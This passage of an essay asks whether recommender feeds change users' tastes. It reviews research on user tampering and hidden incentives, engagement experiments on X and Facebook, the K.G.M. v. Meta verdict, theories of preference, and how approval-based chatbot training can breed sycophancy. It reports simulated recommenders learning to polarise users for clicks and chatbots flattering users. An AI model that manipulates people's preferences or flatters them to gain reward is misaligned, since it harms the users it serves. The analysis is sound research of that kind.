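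A myopic system can still change a user's taste. If the feed happens to show the new kind of post once, perhaps to collect data, the user's taste changes and the post now earns 0.9, so the system picks it every time from then on. A change in someone's taste therefore doesn't prove that the system was optimising for the change.

The numbers also don't measure whether the change is bad. The clicks would look the same whether the new posts were about conspiracy theories or classical music.

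### Selection without planning

A company can end up with the same behaviour even if its ranker never looks ahead. Suppose it A/B tests two such rankers, one of which adds a bonus of 0.4 to unfamiliar kinds of post. With the bonus, the new kind scores 0.7 in the first round and beats the familiar post. After three rounds, users with that ranker have clicked 2.1 times on average, against 1.8 in the other group. If people who find more to click on also return more often, retention rises too, and the company keeps the bonus.

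The bonus would have failed a test that stopped after one round, but real tests last longer. Wang and colleagues ran theirs on Pinterest's home feed for three to four weeks, long enough for a quick change in users' tastes to improve the results, but too short for a change that takes a year.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used simulations to study this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They point out that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve either by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. It might change individual people's interests, or drive away the people it predicts badly. An incentive to change users exists whenever doing so would raise the score. Making a system myopic, so that it never sees the later effects of its choices, may hide this incentive from the system but does not remove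 it.

In Krueger and colleagues' simplest test, a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, and basic learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, cooperation became common, even though each learner still trained only on immediate reward. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well because of their own earlier cooperation, so they were more likely to be copied.

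Another common training method, Q-learning, produced cooperation in three of five runs without such selection. It had been set to ignore future rewards, but that setting evidently doesn't reliably make a system myopic.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site where showing an article always increased a simulated reader's interest in its subject. With selection between learners, predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Learners produced by selection also changed readers more than equally accurate learners trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. This extra influence appeared only in fairly capable systems, which fits Russell's warning that a more intelligent algorithm would do worse damage.

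Population-based training copies everything a learner has learned, many times in a single run, whereas a company running A/B tests compares a few versions over several weeks. The experiment therefore shows that selection can bring out this behaviour in myopic systems, but not how strongly A/B tests do so.

The researchers tried to prevent the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple game, but not on the news site. A platform could similarly reassign users to different test versions every day, but then it couldn't tell which version made people come back, which is often the purpose of the test.

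### Measuring a change of taste

Engagement is a poor guide to whether a feed has changed its users' tastes, because it measures how they react given their current tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) propose also asking how users would have reacted to the same posts if their tastes had not changed.

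In the three-round example, the new kind of post gets 2.1 clicks as the user's taste changes, but would have got 0.9 if that taste had stayed the same. The familiar posts get 1.8 either way. Adding the two figures gives 3.0 for the new kind and 3.6 for the familiar posts, so a system that maximised the sum would show the familiar posts and leave the user's taste unchanged.

People's tastes also change without an algorithm, and a system that tried to prevent all change would be a nuisance. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a third figure for how well the posts would have suited the tastes the user would have developed on a feed of random items. They tested the approach on simulated users, comparing a myopic ranker with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. The penalised versions maximised all three figures together.

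| Ranker | Engagement with tastes as they develop | With original tastes | With tastes from a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got the most engagement by drawing users towards a small range of tastes. They ended up watching things they would have got nothing out of with their original tastes. The myopic ranker had the same effect to a lesser degree. The penalty prevented most of the shift, but engagement under reinforcement learning fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but few companies would agree.

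A real platform can't directly observe its users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from what the simulated users had seen and chosen. A penalised ranker trained against this model did nearly as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves. The model put the rankers in the right order, but it overestimated the combined score of the harmful one, unpenalised reinforcement learning, at 8.91 instead of 6.33.

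These results depend heavily on how the researchers designed the simulated users. They gave the users regions of taste where choices became less random, and deliberately chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would respond to the incentive to move users into those regions. The users' "preferences" are also whatever drives their next choice, so the simulation doesn't represent the considered, long-term preferences in Altman's complaint. A random feed is also a questionable standard of what is natural, since it would show most people a great deal they would never look for.

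### Showing people the other side on purpose

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender on five simulated users with different political views. The recommender showed each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. In the simulation, seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side. The researchers based this rule on experiments in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

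The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out the user's politics. During the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, it recommended what the user already liked.

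Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing post initially lowers expected clicks by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1. With 20 recommendations left, doing so increases total expected clicks if it raises the user's chance of clicking on each later left-wing post by more than 0.015. A small effect on taste can therefore make up for the initial loss if enough recommendations remain.

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between user tampering being learnable and a system exploiting it. Tampering is learnable if the system's choices can change the user's preferences and doing so would increase the system's reward. A system exploits tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training wouldn't have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system intends to manipulate anyone.

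It also distinguishes user tampering from the more familiar worry that an AI system will interfere with its own scoring. In user tampering, the score is still an accurate count of clicks, but the recommender has changed the person clicking, so fixes designed to protect the score don't help.

The experiment also gives a reason for doubt. A crude rule that picked the first ten posts at random, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as much reward as the tampering strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because the recommender kept learning to tamper when harmless alternatives were nearly as good. But the result also suggests that deliberate tampering brought little extra reward, even in a setting designed to make it possible. The comparison is imperfect, since the random posts would have polarised some users by accident.

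### Is it happening already?

None of this work involved real people. In April 2021, zdgroff raised the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. zdgroff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change people's preferences, but doubted that current systems did. zdgroff argued that changing people is hard, and that any gain from it would be too small to distinguish from noise, or much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like.

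The three-round example makes the change look easy because a single post triples the user's interest. If the chance of a click on the new kind instead starts at 0.3 and rises by just 0.01 with each showing, the feed has to show it 61 times before the total expected clicks match those from showing familiar posts instead. A system that optimises for clicks over one evening might therefore never move away from the familiar posts.

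Noise is less of an obstacle for a large platform. Nobody could detect a one-point rise in one person's click rate, but an A/B test with about 33,000 people in each group would usually detect a rise from 30% to 31%. Platforms test changes on far more people than that.

The commenter reallyeli offered a simpler explanation for extreme content in feeds: people click on it. An algorithm that shows people whatever gets the most clicks will show them extreme posts. They may become more extreme as a result, but that isn't why the algorithm selected the posts. Another commenter, SamClarke, replied that it doesn't matter whether the algorithm radicalises people intentionally if changing their preferences is a good way to raise its score. reallyeli then asked, without mentioning intentions, whether training would still produce an algorithm that showed as many extreme posts if those posts didn't make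 people more predictable, and guessed that it would. That question is close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for whether a system exploits user tampering.

The distinction matters more to anyone trying to prevent changes in people's views than to the people whose views have changed. If the simpler explanation is right, making a ranker more myopic won't help, because extreme posts get more immediate clicks.

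Ozzie Gooen pointed out that news organisations seem to change people's preferences too, so a feed that leads people to news organisations could also change their preferences. zdgroff replied that this might be an effect of information or misinformation rather than a change in what people fundamentally want. Gooen thought the two were hard to tell apart. Someone who changes their mind about abortion after watching a series of videos may have learned something, come to care about something new, or both.

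### How far ahead real feeds look

One commenter, Flodorner, became more worried on learning that Facebook had used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the system. Facebook had previously scored each notification with a weighted sum of predicted reactions, much as feeds score posts. The new system estimated the long-term reward from sending a notification and from dropping it, then sent it if the reward from sending was higher by a large enough margin. The reward counted activity on Facebook, with a penalty for each notification sent.

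For certain types of notification, the new system significantly increased activity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says it did better because the earlier system couldn't account for value that arrived long after the decision to send. Some of that value might come from a changed habit, but Gauci and colleagues didn't measure habits or preferences. The system also didn't rank a feed.

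Reinforcement learning has since spread to feeds themselves. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on a video platform with 40 million users. Compared with a policy that chose each video for its immediate reward, reinforcement learning increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. The system optimised over a single session, so its training could have rewarded changing a user's tastes if that increased viewing within minutes, but not if the increase came a month later. The same training could also teach a feed to place a very engaging clip nine minutes into a session.

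*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and an author. In late 2024, Kuaishou used it for 20% of the users of its short-video feed. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which the company considers large increases at its scale.

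Companies can train feeds for long-term goals without reinforcement learning. Pinterest has trained a ranker to promote Pins that people are likely to save and revisit. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that revisits rose by around 1% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, and that the increase was larger over seven days than on the same day.

So the incentive that Russell describes is no longer hypothetical, at least for systems that look beyond the next click. But these gains don't show that the systems change people's tastes, because they could all come from better timing or from finding things that people already wanted. The small gains at Kuaishou lend some support to zdgroff's view, since a powerful way of changing people should produce larger gains over two months. But Kuaishou compared the system with its ordinary feed, which may already have much of the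 same effect after years of testing.

### Experiments on political attitudes

Politics is where Russell expected the damage, and researchers have studied it most. They have found less than he feared, but more than nothing.

Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of YouTube's recommendations have found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a feed surrounds people with views like their own. This counts against the simplest account, that feeds make people more extreme, since a feed can hardly do that without showing them a narrower or more extreme selection. But an audit of recommendations can't show whether viewers' tastes have changed. Guess and colleagues did measure political attitudes in their experiment on Facebook and Instagram, and found that a chronological feed had no detectable effect on them or on polarisation.

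Removing an algorithm might not undo its effects, so the people whom Gauthier and colleagues switched to X's ranked feed are more informative. By the end of the experiment, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. Across all the questions on policy and current events, their answers shifted towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

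Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. One would expect this if the ranked feed had already changed people's views, as in the three-round example, where the user's taste doesn't return to 0.3 when the feed stops showing the new posts.

At least one mechanism besides Russell's also fits these results. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% against 14.6%) and less than half as many posts from news outlets. People who switched to the ranked feed had started following conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds ended up with about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't switched, although this figure comes from a small subsample. Their views may have stayed where they were because they were still reading the same activists, in which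 case the lasting change was partly in which accounts they followed.

The two groups also differed before the experiment. X showed the ranked feed by default, and only 24% of participants had chosen the chronological one. Those who had were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out the influence of traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

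The experiment gives mixed support to the claim that feeds make people more extreme. It found no effect on party allegiance or hostility between the parties. Democrats' views hardly changed, and the shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. Some people on the right may therefore have moved further right, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

It also provides no evidence that X's algorithm promoted conservative activists because of how they would later affect users. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so reallyeli's explanation may be enough. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, which would have nothing to do with predictability.

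The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues gives firmer evidence that the order of posts can affect people's feelings. Moving hostile political posts up or down the feed changed how participants felt about the other party. But the researchers chose this change themselves, so the result doesn't show what an algorithm would learn to do to get clicks.

Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would test Russell's central claim. zdgroff suggested giving a recommender system to one group of people but not another, then putting everyone in the same environment to see whether the first group had become easier to predict. On X, both groups would then get new accounts with identical follow lists, so that any difference had to come from the users. reallyeli objected that even a positive result wouldn't show why the algorithm had selected the posts that changed them. To find out, a platform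 would need to train a second ranker that wasn't rewarded for the effects of its posts on later behaviour, then check whether it still showed people the same things.

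## Whose wishes does a feed fail to serve?

If a feed can change what people want, asking them afterwards whether it serves them may prove little. But their earlier wishes aren't obviously a better standard, and the company and users' parents and neighbours have wishes too. Altman sides with the user, and with the user's long-term preference over the short-term one, but people dispute both choices.

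### Why should the planner win?

A man who opens his feed in bed at eleven wants to stop after ten minutes, but at ten past he wants another clip. Both wishes are his, so calling the first one his real preference requires some reason other than that it sounds more respectable.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that people have desires about their desires. He describes an unwilling addict who wants a drug, also wants to stay off it, and wants the second desire to be the one that moves him. When he takes the drug, he acts on the desire he wanted to resist. A willing addict is glad to have the craving. Altman's word "overrides" is accurate if the man in bed resembles the unwilling addict, but it doesn't describe a willing scroller who watches for just as long.

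Gary Watson, another philosopher, objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still a desire, and asked why it should have authority over other desires. For example, the man may disown his taste for videos only because his father called television a waste of time.

Demand for commitment devices is a second reason. Many people will give up money to limit their own later use, as the experiment with screen-time limits showed, so they foresee the conflict and take a side in it. But the planner needs a device because he acts first and won't be in charge at midnight, whereas the scroller already has the phone in his hand. If the scroller could restrict the planner for the same price, he might pay for that too. Paying for a limit therefore shows that there is a conflict and which side the person takes when calm, but it doesn't prove that people judge better when they are calm.

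The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argue that heavy use need not involve a conflict. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), people know that using something today will increase their appetite for it later and may make them worse off, and they take this into account. Suppose an hour of videos is worth 10 to the man tonight, and the stronger habit makes each of the next three evenings worse by 2. The hour is worth 4 overall, so if an early night is worth only 3, he should watch. On Thursday he may wish the habit were weaker and still think the hour was worth it, as a borrower can wish for a smaller debt without regretting buying the house.

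This may describe some heavy users well, but it doesn't fit the man in bed, because a rational addict would have planned the hour. He also wouldn't pay for a limit, which could only stop him from doing what he had already judged best. In their experiment, Allcott and colleagues told participants three weeks in advance that they would be paid for cutting down. People who thought ahead as Becker and Murphy suppose would have started cutting down at once, since a weaker habit would make the paid weeks easier. In their working paper, Allcott and colleagues concluded that people are inattentive to habit formation.

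Robert Sugden, also an economist, has a different objection to the planner's authority. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that economists who "correct" people's choices imagine a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They expect to find consistent preferences once they remove the shell's errors, but psychology gives little reason to believe in such an agent. The diner customer who orders cake when the cake case is near the door, and eggs when it isn't, could reason faultlessly, know everything about both dishes, and still find cake more attractive after walking past it. The choice of cake would then involve no error, so economists would have no hidden preference for eggs to recover.

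Sugden would rather judge an arrangement by how much opportunity it gives people to get what they want, whenever they want it. By that standard, a feed fails users when it takes options away from them, and one regretted evening counts for little. His objection is less damaging to Altman than to the economists, because the man could have told anyone his plan at eleven, so nobody has to reconstruct it from his errors. The objection does apply to a platform that claims to know what its users would want if they were fully rational.

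### When may a choice be discounted?

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to do without the inner agent in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They begin by treating every choice as valid. They describe a choice by the set of available options, X, and by what they call an ancillary condition, d. This is a feature of the situation, such as the time of day or the order of a menu, that may affect the choice but isn't part of what the person gets. Let C(X, d) be the options that the person is willing to choose from X under condition d. Then x counts as better than y only if

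y is not in C(X, d) for any X that contains both x and y, under any d.

In words, the person never chooses y when x is available. If his choices conflict, the rule doesn't rank the options. For example, the man picks sleep over an hour of videos when planning his evening, but picks the videos at ten past eleven, so neither counts as better. The rule can still rank other options. If he would always choose an hour of clips over an hour of advertisements, then by the rule a feed that replaced the clips with advertisements would be worse for him.

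Bernheim and Rangel let an economist break a deadlock by discarding a choice if there is evidence, apart from the choices themselves, that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road and are sometimes hit by a car coming from the right, though nobody concludes from this that they wanted to be hit.

For the man in bed, the answer depends on what he believes. If he thinks it is 11:20 when it is really 11:40, he is wrong about how much sleep he is giving up, so his choice to continue can be set aside. An app that hid the clock would encourage such mistakes. If he knows the time and how he will feel in the morning, his choice counts. The same test applies to his plan to stop at ten past, which he may have made because he forgot that he never falls asleep before midnight.

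A feed also divides the choice into small pieces. The man chooses about twenty seconds of video 150 times, without ever being offered the full fifty minutes at once. Suppose a screen at ten past eleven asked him to choose between stopping and watching 150 more clips, and he stopped. His choice about the same outcome would then depend on how the app put the question. One could argue for discarding the clip-by-clip choices because he can't see the total when he makes them, but this would require evidence that people in the middle of a session misjudge how much longer they will stay. People forecast their average daily use fairly accurately, but that doesn't show how well they judge the time left in a session.

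*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that repairs of this kind expose the weakness of relying on preferences. Someone has to decide which conditions are ancillary and what counts as full information, and the record of choices isn't enough to decide either. And because the method only excludes distorted choices, it may not show what the person cares about.

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to record people's values together with the reasons for them. If a woman uses an app to stay close to her sister, such a system could tell the difference between a message from her sister and an hour of strangers' videos, although both produce engagement. They also want to distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. Russell's complaint depends on that distinction, since people's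 tastes also change for good reasons. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical.

### A plan that asks too much

Sometimes the long-term preference looks like the mistaken one. Suppose a law student decides on 1 January to give up all leisure until her exams in June. Each evening she has three free half-hours, and each is worth 4 to her if she studies. If she watches videos instead, the first half-hour is worth 6 because she is tired, the second 3 and the third 1.

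| Time spent on videos | Value of the evening |
|---|---|
| None (her plan) | 12 |
| Half an hour | 14 |
| One hour | 13 |
| An hour and a half | 10 |

Her plan to watch nothing is better than watching all evening, but watching for an hour, which she would call weakness, is better still. A feed that followed her stated long-term preference would show her nothing and leave her 2 points below the best evening, while one that held her attention to the end would leave her 4 points below it.

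Frankfurt's account doesn't identify the mistake, because she rejects her wish to rest as firmly as the unwilling addict rejects his desire for the drug. Bernheim and Rangel could discard the plan if she had misjudged how tiring five months of study would be. But the values in the table still need a source, and they match neither her view in January nor her inclination at ten at night.

One possible standard is the user's judgment in hindsight, which is also the basis of Altman's six-month test. But that judgment may depend on how long she waits. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found in *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006) that guilt about indulgence fades with time, while regret at having chosen work over pleasure grows. She may therefore judge her scrolling too harshly the next morning and her self-control too harshly years later.

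People who design limits face this problem too. Allcott and colleagues point out that a limit nobody can relax may hold people to choices they later regret and lead them to abandon the tool, while one that is too easy to relax does very little. A possible compromise is to make people wait a few minutes before an extension takes effect. If temptation fades that quickly, they are deciding about a time when the pull will be weaker. If the student still wants her half-hour after the wait, that is a reason to think the plan was too strict. A delay therefore gives the plan some weight without assuming that it is right. Most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, let people override a limit immediately.

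### Aligned to the owner

Zvi Mowshowitz responded to Altman's essay in 2025 with an objection that applies even if everyone agrees about the planner. He argued that feeds are clearly aligned to the companies that run them. In his view, everybody knows how to make feeds far better aligned with their users, and why companies don't do it. On this view, the engineers have succeeded at their task, and the fault is in the incentives. He still found Altman's example helpful because it shows that "aligned" has to mean aligned with somebody.

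Edelman and colleagues describe how this can happen without anyone wishing users ill. A user wants meaningful connection, but the platform tracks daily active users, its advertisers track ad views, and investors track quarterly revenue. At each step, people respond to the measure that matters for their own position, so the result reflects little of what the user wanted.

But good incentives aren't enough. In the two-system model of a visit, a platform that aims only to please its users still harms them if it treats longer visits as proof that they benefit. Mowshowitz's claim that everybody knows how to do better is also too quick, because it is easy to close an app at midnight but much harder to tell whether someone will be glad of an hour spent on it or regret it.

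The two diagnoses lead to different predictions. If incentives are the whole problem, changing how companies earn money should fix feeds without any new way of learning what users want. A subscription service or a charity should already be able to run a much better feed, and a company that faced large damages should improve its own quickly. If the problem is that companies treat behaviour as preference, a charity that ranked clips by viewing time would keep the man in bed awake just as long, and an advertising company could improve its feed by collecting better evidence of what users want.

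The ragebait on X is a possible example of the second kind. If its former head of product is right, X removed much of it by changing how it used predicted replies, without changing how the company makes money. Still, the two faults can reinforce each other. Surveys and reminders cost money and reduce viewing time, so a company that profits from misreading its users' wishes has little reason to measure them better. Changing the incentives may then be necessary, but it isn't enough, because someone must still do the measuring.

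### The verdict in K.G.M. v. Meta

American courts have begun to change those incentives. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first social media addiction case to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said the apps had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, as defendants.

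According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jurors found that both companies had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms, knew of possible harm to minors, and failed to warn users adequately. They awarded $3 million in compensation and, because they found "malice, oppression or fraud", another $3 million in punitive damages. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta's share of the total is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million. The jurors deliberated for nine days and weren't unanimous.

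K.G.M.'s lawyers built the case on the design of the apps. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online companies from liability for what their users post. The court therefore told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen, as Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains. Her lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, a law firm's summary, also lists algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters.

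She only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Meta blamed other causes, including a turbulent home life, and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it resembles television more than social media, and that she had spent an average of one minute a day on Shorts, its endlessly scrolling feed of short videos.

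The verdict supports the view that the kind of product decisions companies usually settle by A/B test can harm people. It is much weaker evidence about ranking, on which the comparison with AI depends. Autoplay works the same way whatever comes next, but a recommender system has its effect by choosing content, and the jurors couldn't consider what it had chosen. The verdict also doesn't separate the effect of recommendations from that of notifications or the endless scroll. It is a single majority decision about one person, and the jury had to try to separate the effects of the apps from those of the person's circumstances.

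Negligence law also has a different standard from Altman's. The test is whether a company took reasonable care to avoid harm, and a company can fail it without overriding anyone's long-term preference. A six-year-old hardly has a considered preference about her own viewing. Allcott and colleagues think that even adolescents may not have well-formed long-run preferences about social media. With children, the law often relies on parents' wishes instead. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, for example, prohibits algorithmically ranked feeds for users under 18 unless a parent consents.

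The finding about warnings bears more directly on the dispute over choices, because someone who doesn't know how a feature tends to affect her is, in Bernheim and Rangel's terms, mistaken about her options.

### What courts have done since

On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. She held that Section 230 doesn't address the companies' design choices, and found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. regardless of content, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that she also rejected a free-speech defence under the First Amendment.

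Her order also bears on Mowshowitz's diagnosis. In the passages that the plaintiff's lawyers quote in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), she finds substantial evidence of "willful and conscious disregard" for minors' safety at Meta, and evidence suggesting that YouTube put profits ahead of safety concerns about minors. If that is right, the companies did more than misread their users. Meta appealed in July, ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports, and Google has said it will too.

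Claims in the federal courts have also survived, for now. On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals allowed more than 3,000 lawsuits to continue, holding that the companies had appealed too early because Section 230 gives them a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, stresses that the court did not decide whether Section 230 covers these claims. A 2024 ruling by the Third Circuit is more closely related to ranking. It allowed a case against TikTok to go ahead, finding that Section 230 didn't necessarily bar claims about the platform's recommendation of harmful material, according to IBTimes UK's *Federal Court Rejects Meta and TikTok Immunity*.

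States have won larger sums. The Korea Times' *US court rules Meta, tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) describes a New Mexico case in which a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety. In August, a judge there found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million and introduce measures to protect young people.

On 26 August, Meta settled with nearly all the other states. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) values the deal at $17.1 billion, while *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts it at up to $18 billion. Meta describes the changes for teenagers as strict time limits, no access at night and no notifications during school hours (quoted in *Meta Settles Social Media Addiction Suit Ahead of Bellwether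 Trial*, Legal Reader).

None of these changes required Meta to learn anything new about what teenagers want. It could presumably have made them years earlier, and it agreed to them when the alternative became expensive, much as one would expect from the incentive diagnosis. But the changes are blunt. A time limit, for example, cuts off a conversation with a friend as readily as a run of clips the user will regret, and it doesn't change which posts the feed selects in the remaining time. If misread behaviour is part of the problem, these changes won't fix it.

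One reported term suggests that a company's incentives depend on its rivals. Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that Meta will withhold $5.3 billion of the total unless TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements. If Instagram closes at night and TikTok stays open, some teenagers will switch apps.

In October, Meta settled with two more teenagers whose claims were about to go to a second trial in Los Angeles. Snap, the only remaining defendant, argued that its app opens to a camera, not a feed. Morris, citing Bloomberg, reports about 9,800 pending personal injury cases, including some 2,000 from school districts. If each case cost the companies $2 million, which is at the lower end of the reported settlements, the total would be nearly $20 billion. This is only a rough guide to the financial pressure, because many cases may fail and the districts' claims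 could be worth far more.

Whether the pressure improves feeds depends on what courts penalise. Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features, which people would rather not have if they chose in advance, from engaging ones, which make people want to allow themselves more time. Both increase use, so a court would be wrong to treat long hours as proof of harm, just as a platform is wrong to treat them as proof of satisfaction. Applying the distinction also means siding with the planner, because the distinction rests on what people would choose in advance.

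### When every user is content

Mowshowitz asked whether a feed would be aligned even if it matched each user's considered wishes. It might be so good that people used it more than is good for everyone, or it might never push them to make new friends.

The conflict could arise in a town of 1,000 adults. On reflection, none of them wants to spend an evening reading about council meetings, which would leave each reader 1 unit worse off. If 200 of them did so, the councillors would behave better and every resident would gain 5 units, for a total gain of 5,000 against a loss of 200. But one reader more or less makes almost no difference, so each resident reasonably leaves the reading to others. A feed that follows everyone's long-term preference about their own evening contains no council news, and the town is 4,800 units worse off than it could be.

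The residents of this town lose because of what is missing from other people's feeds, though none of them has a self-control problem or regrets an evening spent on the feed. They might vote for a rule that put council news in every feed, including their own. The same people can therefore want one thing for their own conduct and another for the town, and Altman's phrase "what we collectively really want over the long-term" leaves unclear which want should decide what the feed shows.

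In other cases, a feed harms people who don't use it. Readers might, after careful thought, want posts that vilify refugees, and no survey of those readers would measure the harm to the refugees. Edelman and colleagues note that a system can be aligned with its operator's intentions but misaligned with society's interests. The same is true of a system aligned with its users. They also object to treating disagreements about values as differences in taste. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another may want limits on harmful speech because it puts dignity and safety first. A ranking of preferences shows that the groups disagree but leaves out their reasons, which they would need to discuss to reach an agreement.

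Somebody then has to decide how far to override users' wishes for everyone else's sake. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the trade-off was slightly less hostility between the parties for slightly worse user experiences. The measurements can't show whether that was worthwhile. A company that decides alone substitutes its own view of society's interests for its users' considered judgment. A legislature has a better claim to decide, since users can vote, but Edelman and colleagues point out that democratic feedback takes years or decades. By comparison, X changed the weight of its "not interested" button at least three times in the autumn of 2026.

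## Do chatbots trained on user approval repeat the pattern?

Feed companies mostly infer what people want from their behaviour. Chatbot developers also ask people to judge replies, and use those judgments to train the model. The judgments are in some ways a better guide than clicks, but people give them as soon as they have read the reply, before they can know how following it will turn out.

Suppose a woman has fallen out with her brother over their mother's care and asks a chatbot whether she was right. One possible reply assures her that she was. Another points out that her brother was probably exhausted and suggests that she call him. She prefers the first and gives it a thumbs-up. The training data won't include whether she and her brother are speaking a month later.

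### Where approval enters the training

A chatbot begins as a language model trained to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later steps. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal replies, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

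Human ratings can supply one of these signals. Nobody could rate every reply by hand, so developers usually pay raters to compare pairs of replies, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the results. In the standard method, the reward model gives each reply a score r, and developers fit the scores so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Let A be the reply that tells the woman she was right and B the one that suggests ringing her brother. If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the two scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training pushes the chatbot towards higher scores but penalises it for moving far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty and training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of A over B by

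e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

With β at 0.1, that is a factor of about 58. A chatbot that gave reply A 20% of the time before training would give it about 94% of the time afterwards, even though 40% of raters preferred B. The numbers are invented and real training is less tidy, but a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

As well as using user approval as a signal, OpenAI rates replies for correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its published rules for model behavior. It says the relative weights of these signals shape the result. X's ranking formula similarly combines weighted signals, and staff at both companies have to choose the weights.

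A rating avoids some of the faults of a click. People click on a headline before reading the article, so a misleading headline gets clicks, but they rate a reply after reading it. A paid rater at a desk in the afternoon also doesn't face the self-control problem that keeps the man in bed awake. But the rater doesn't have to live with the advice, and the woman, who does, presses the button before she knows how it turned out.

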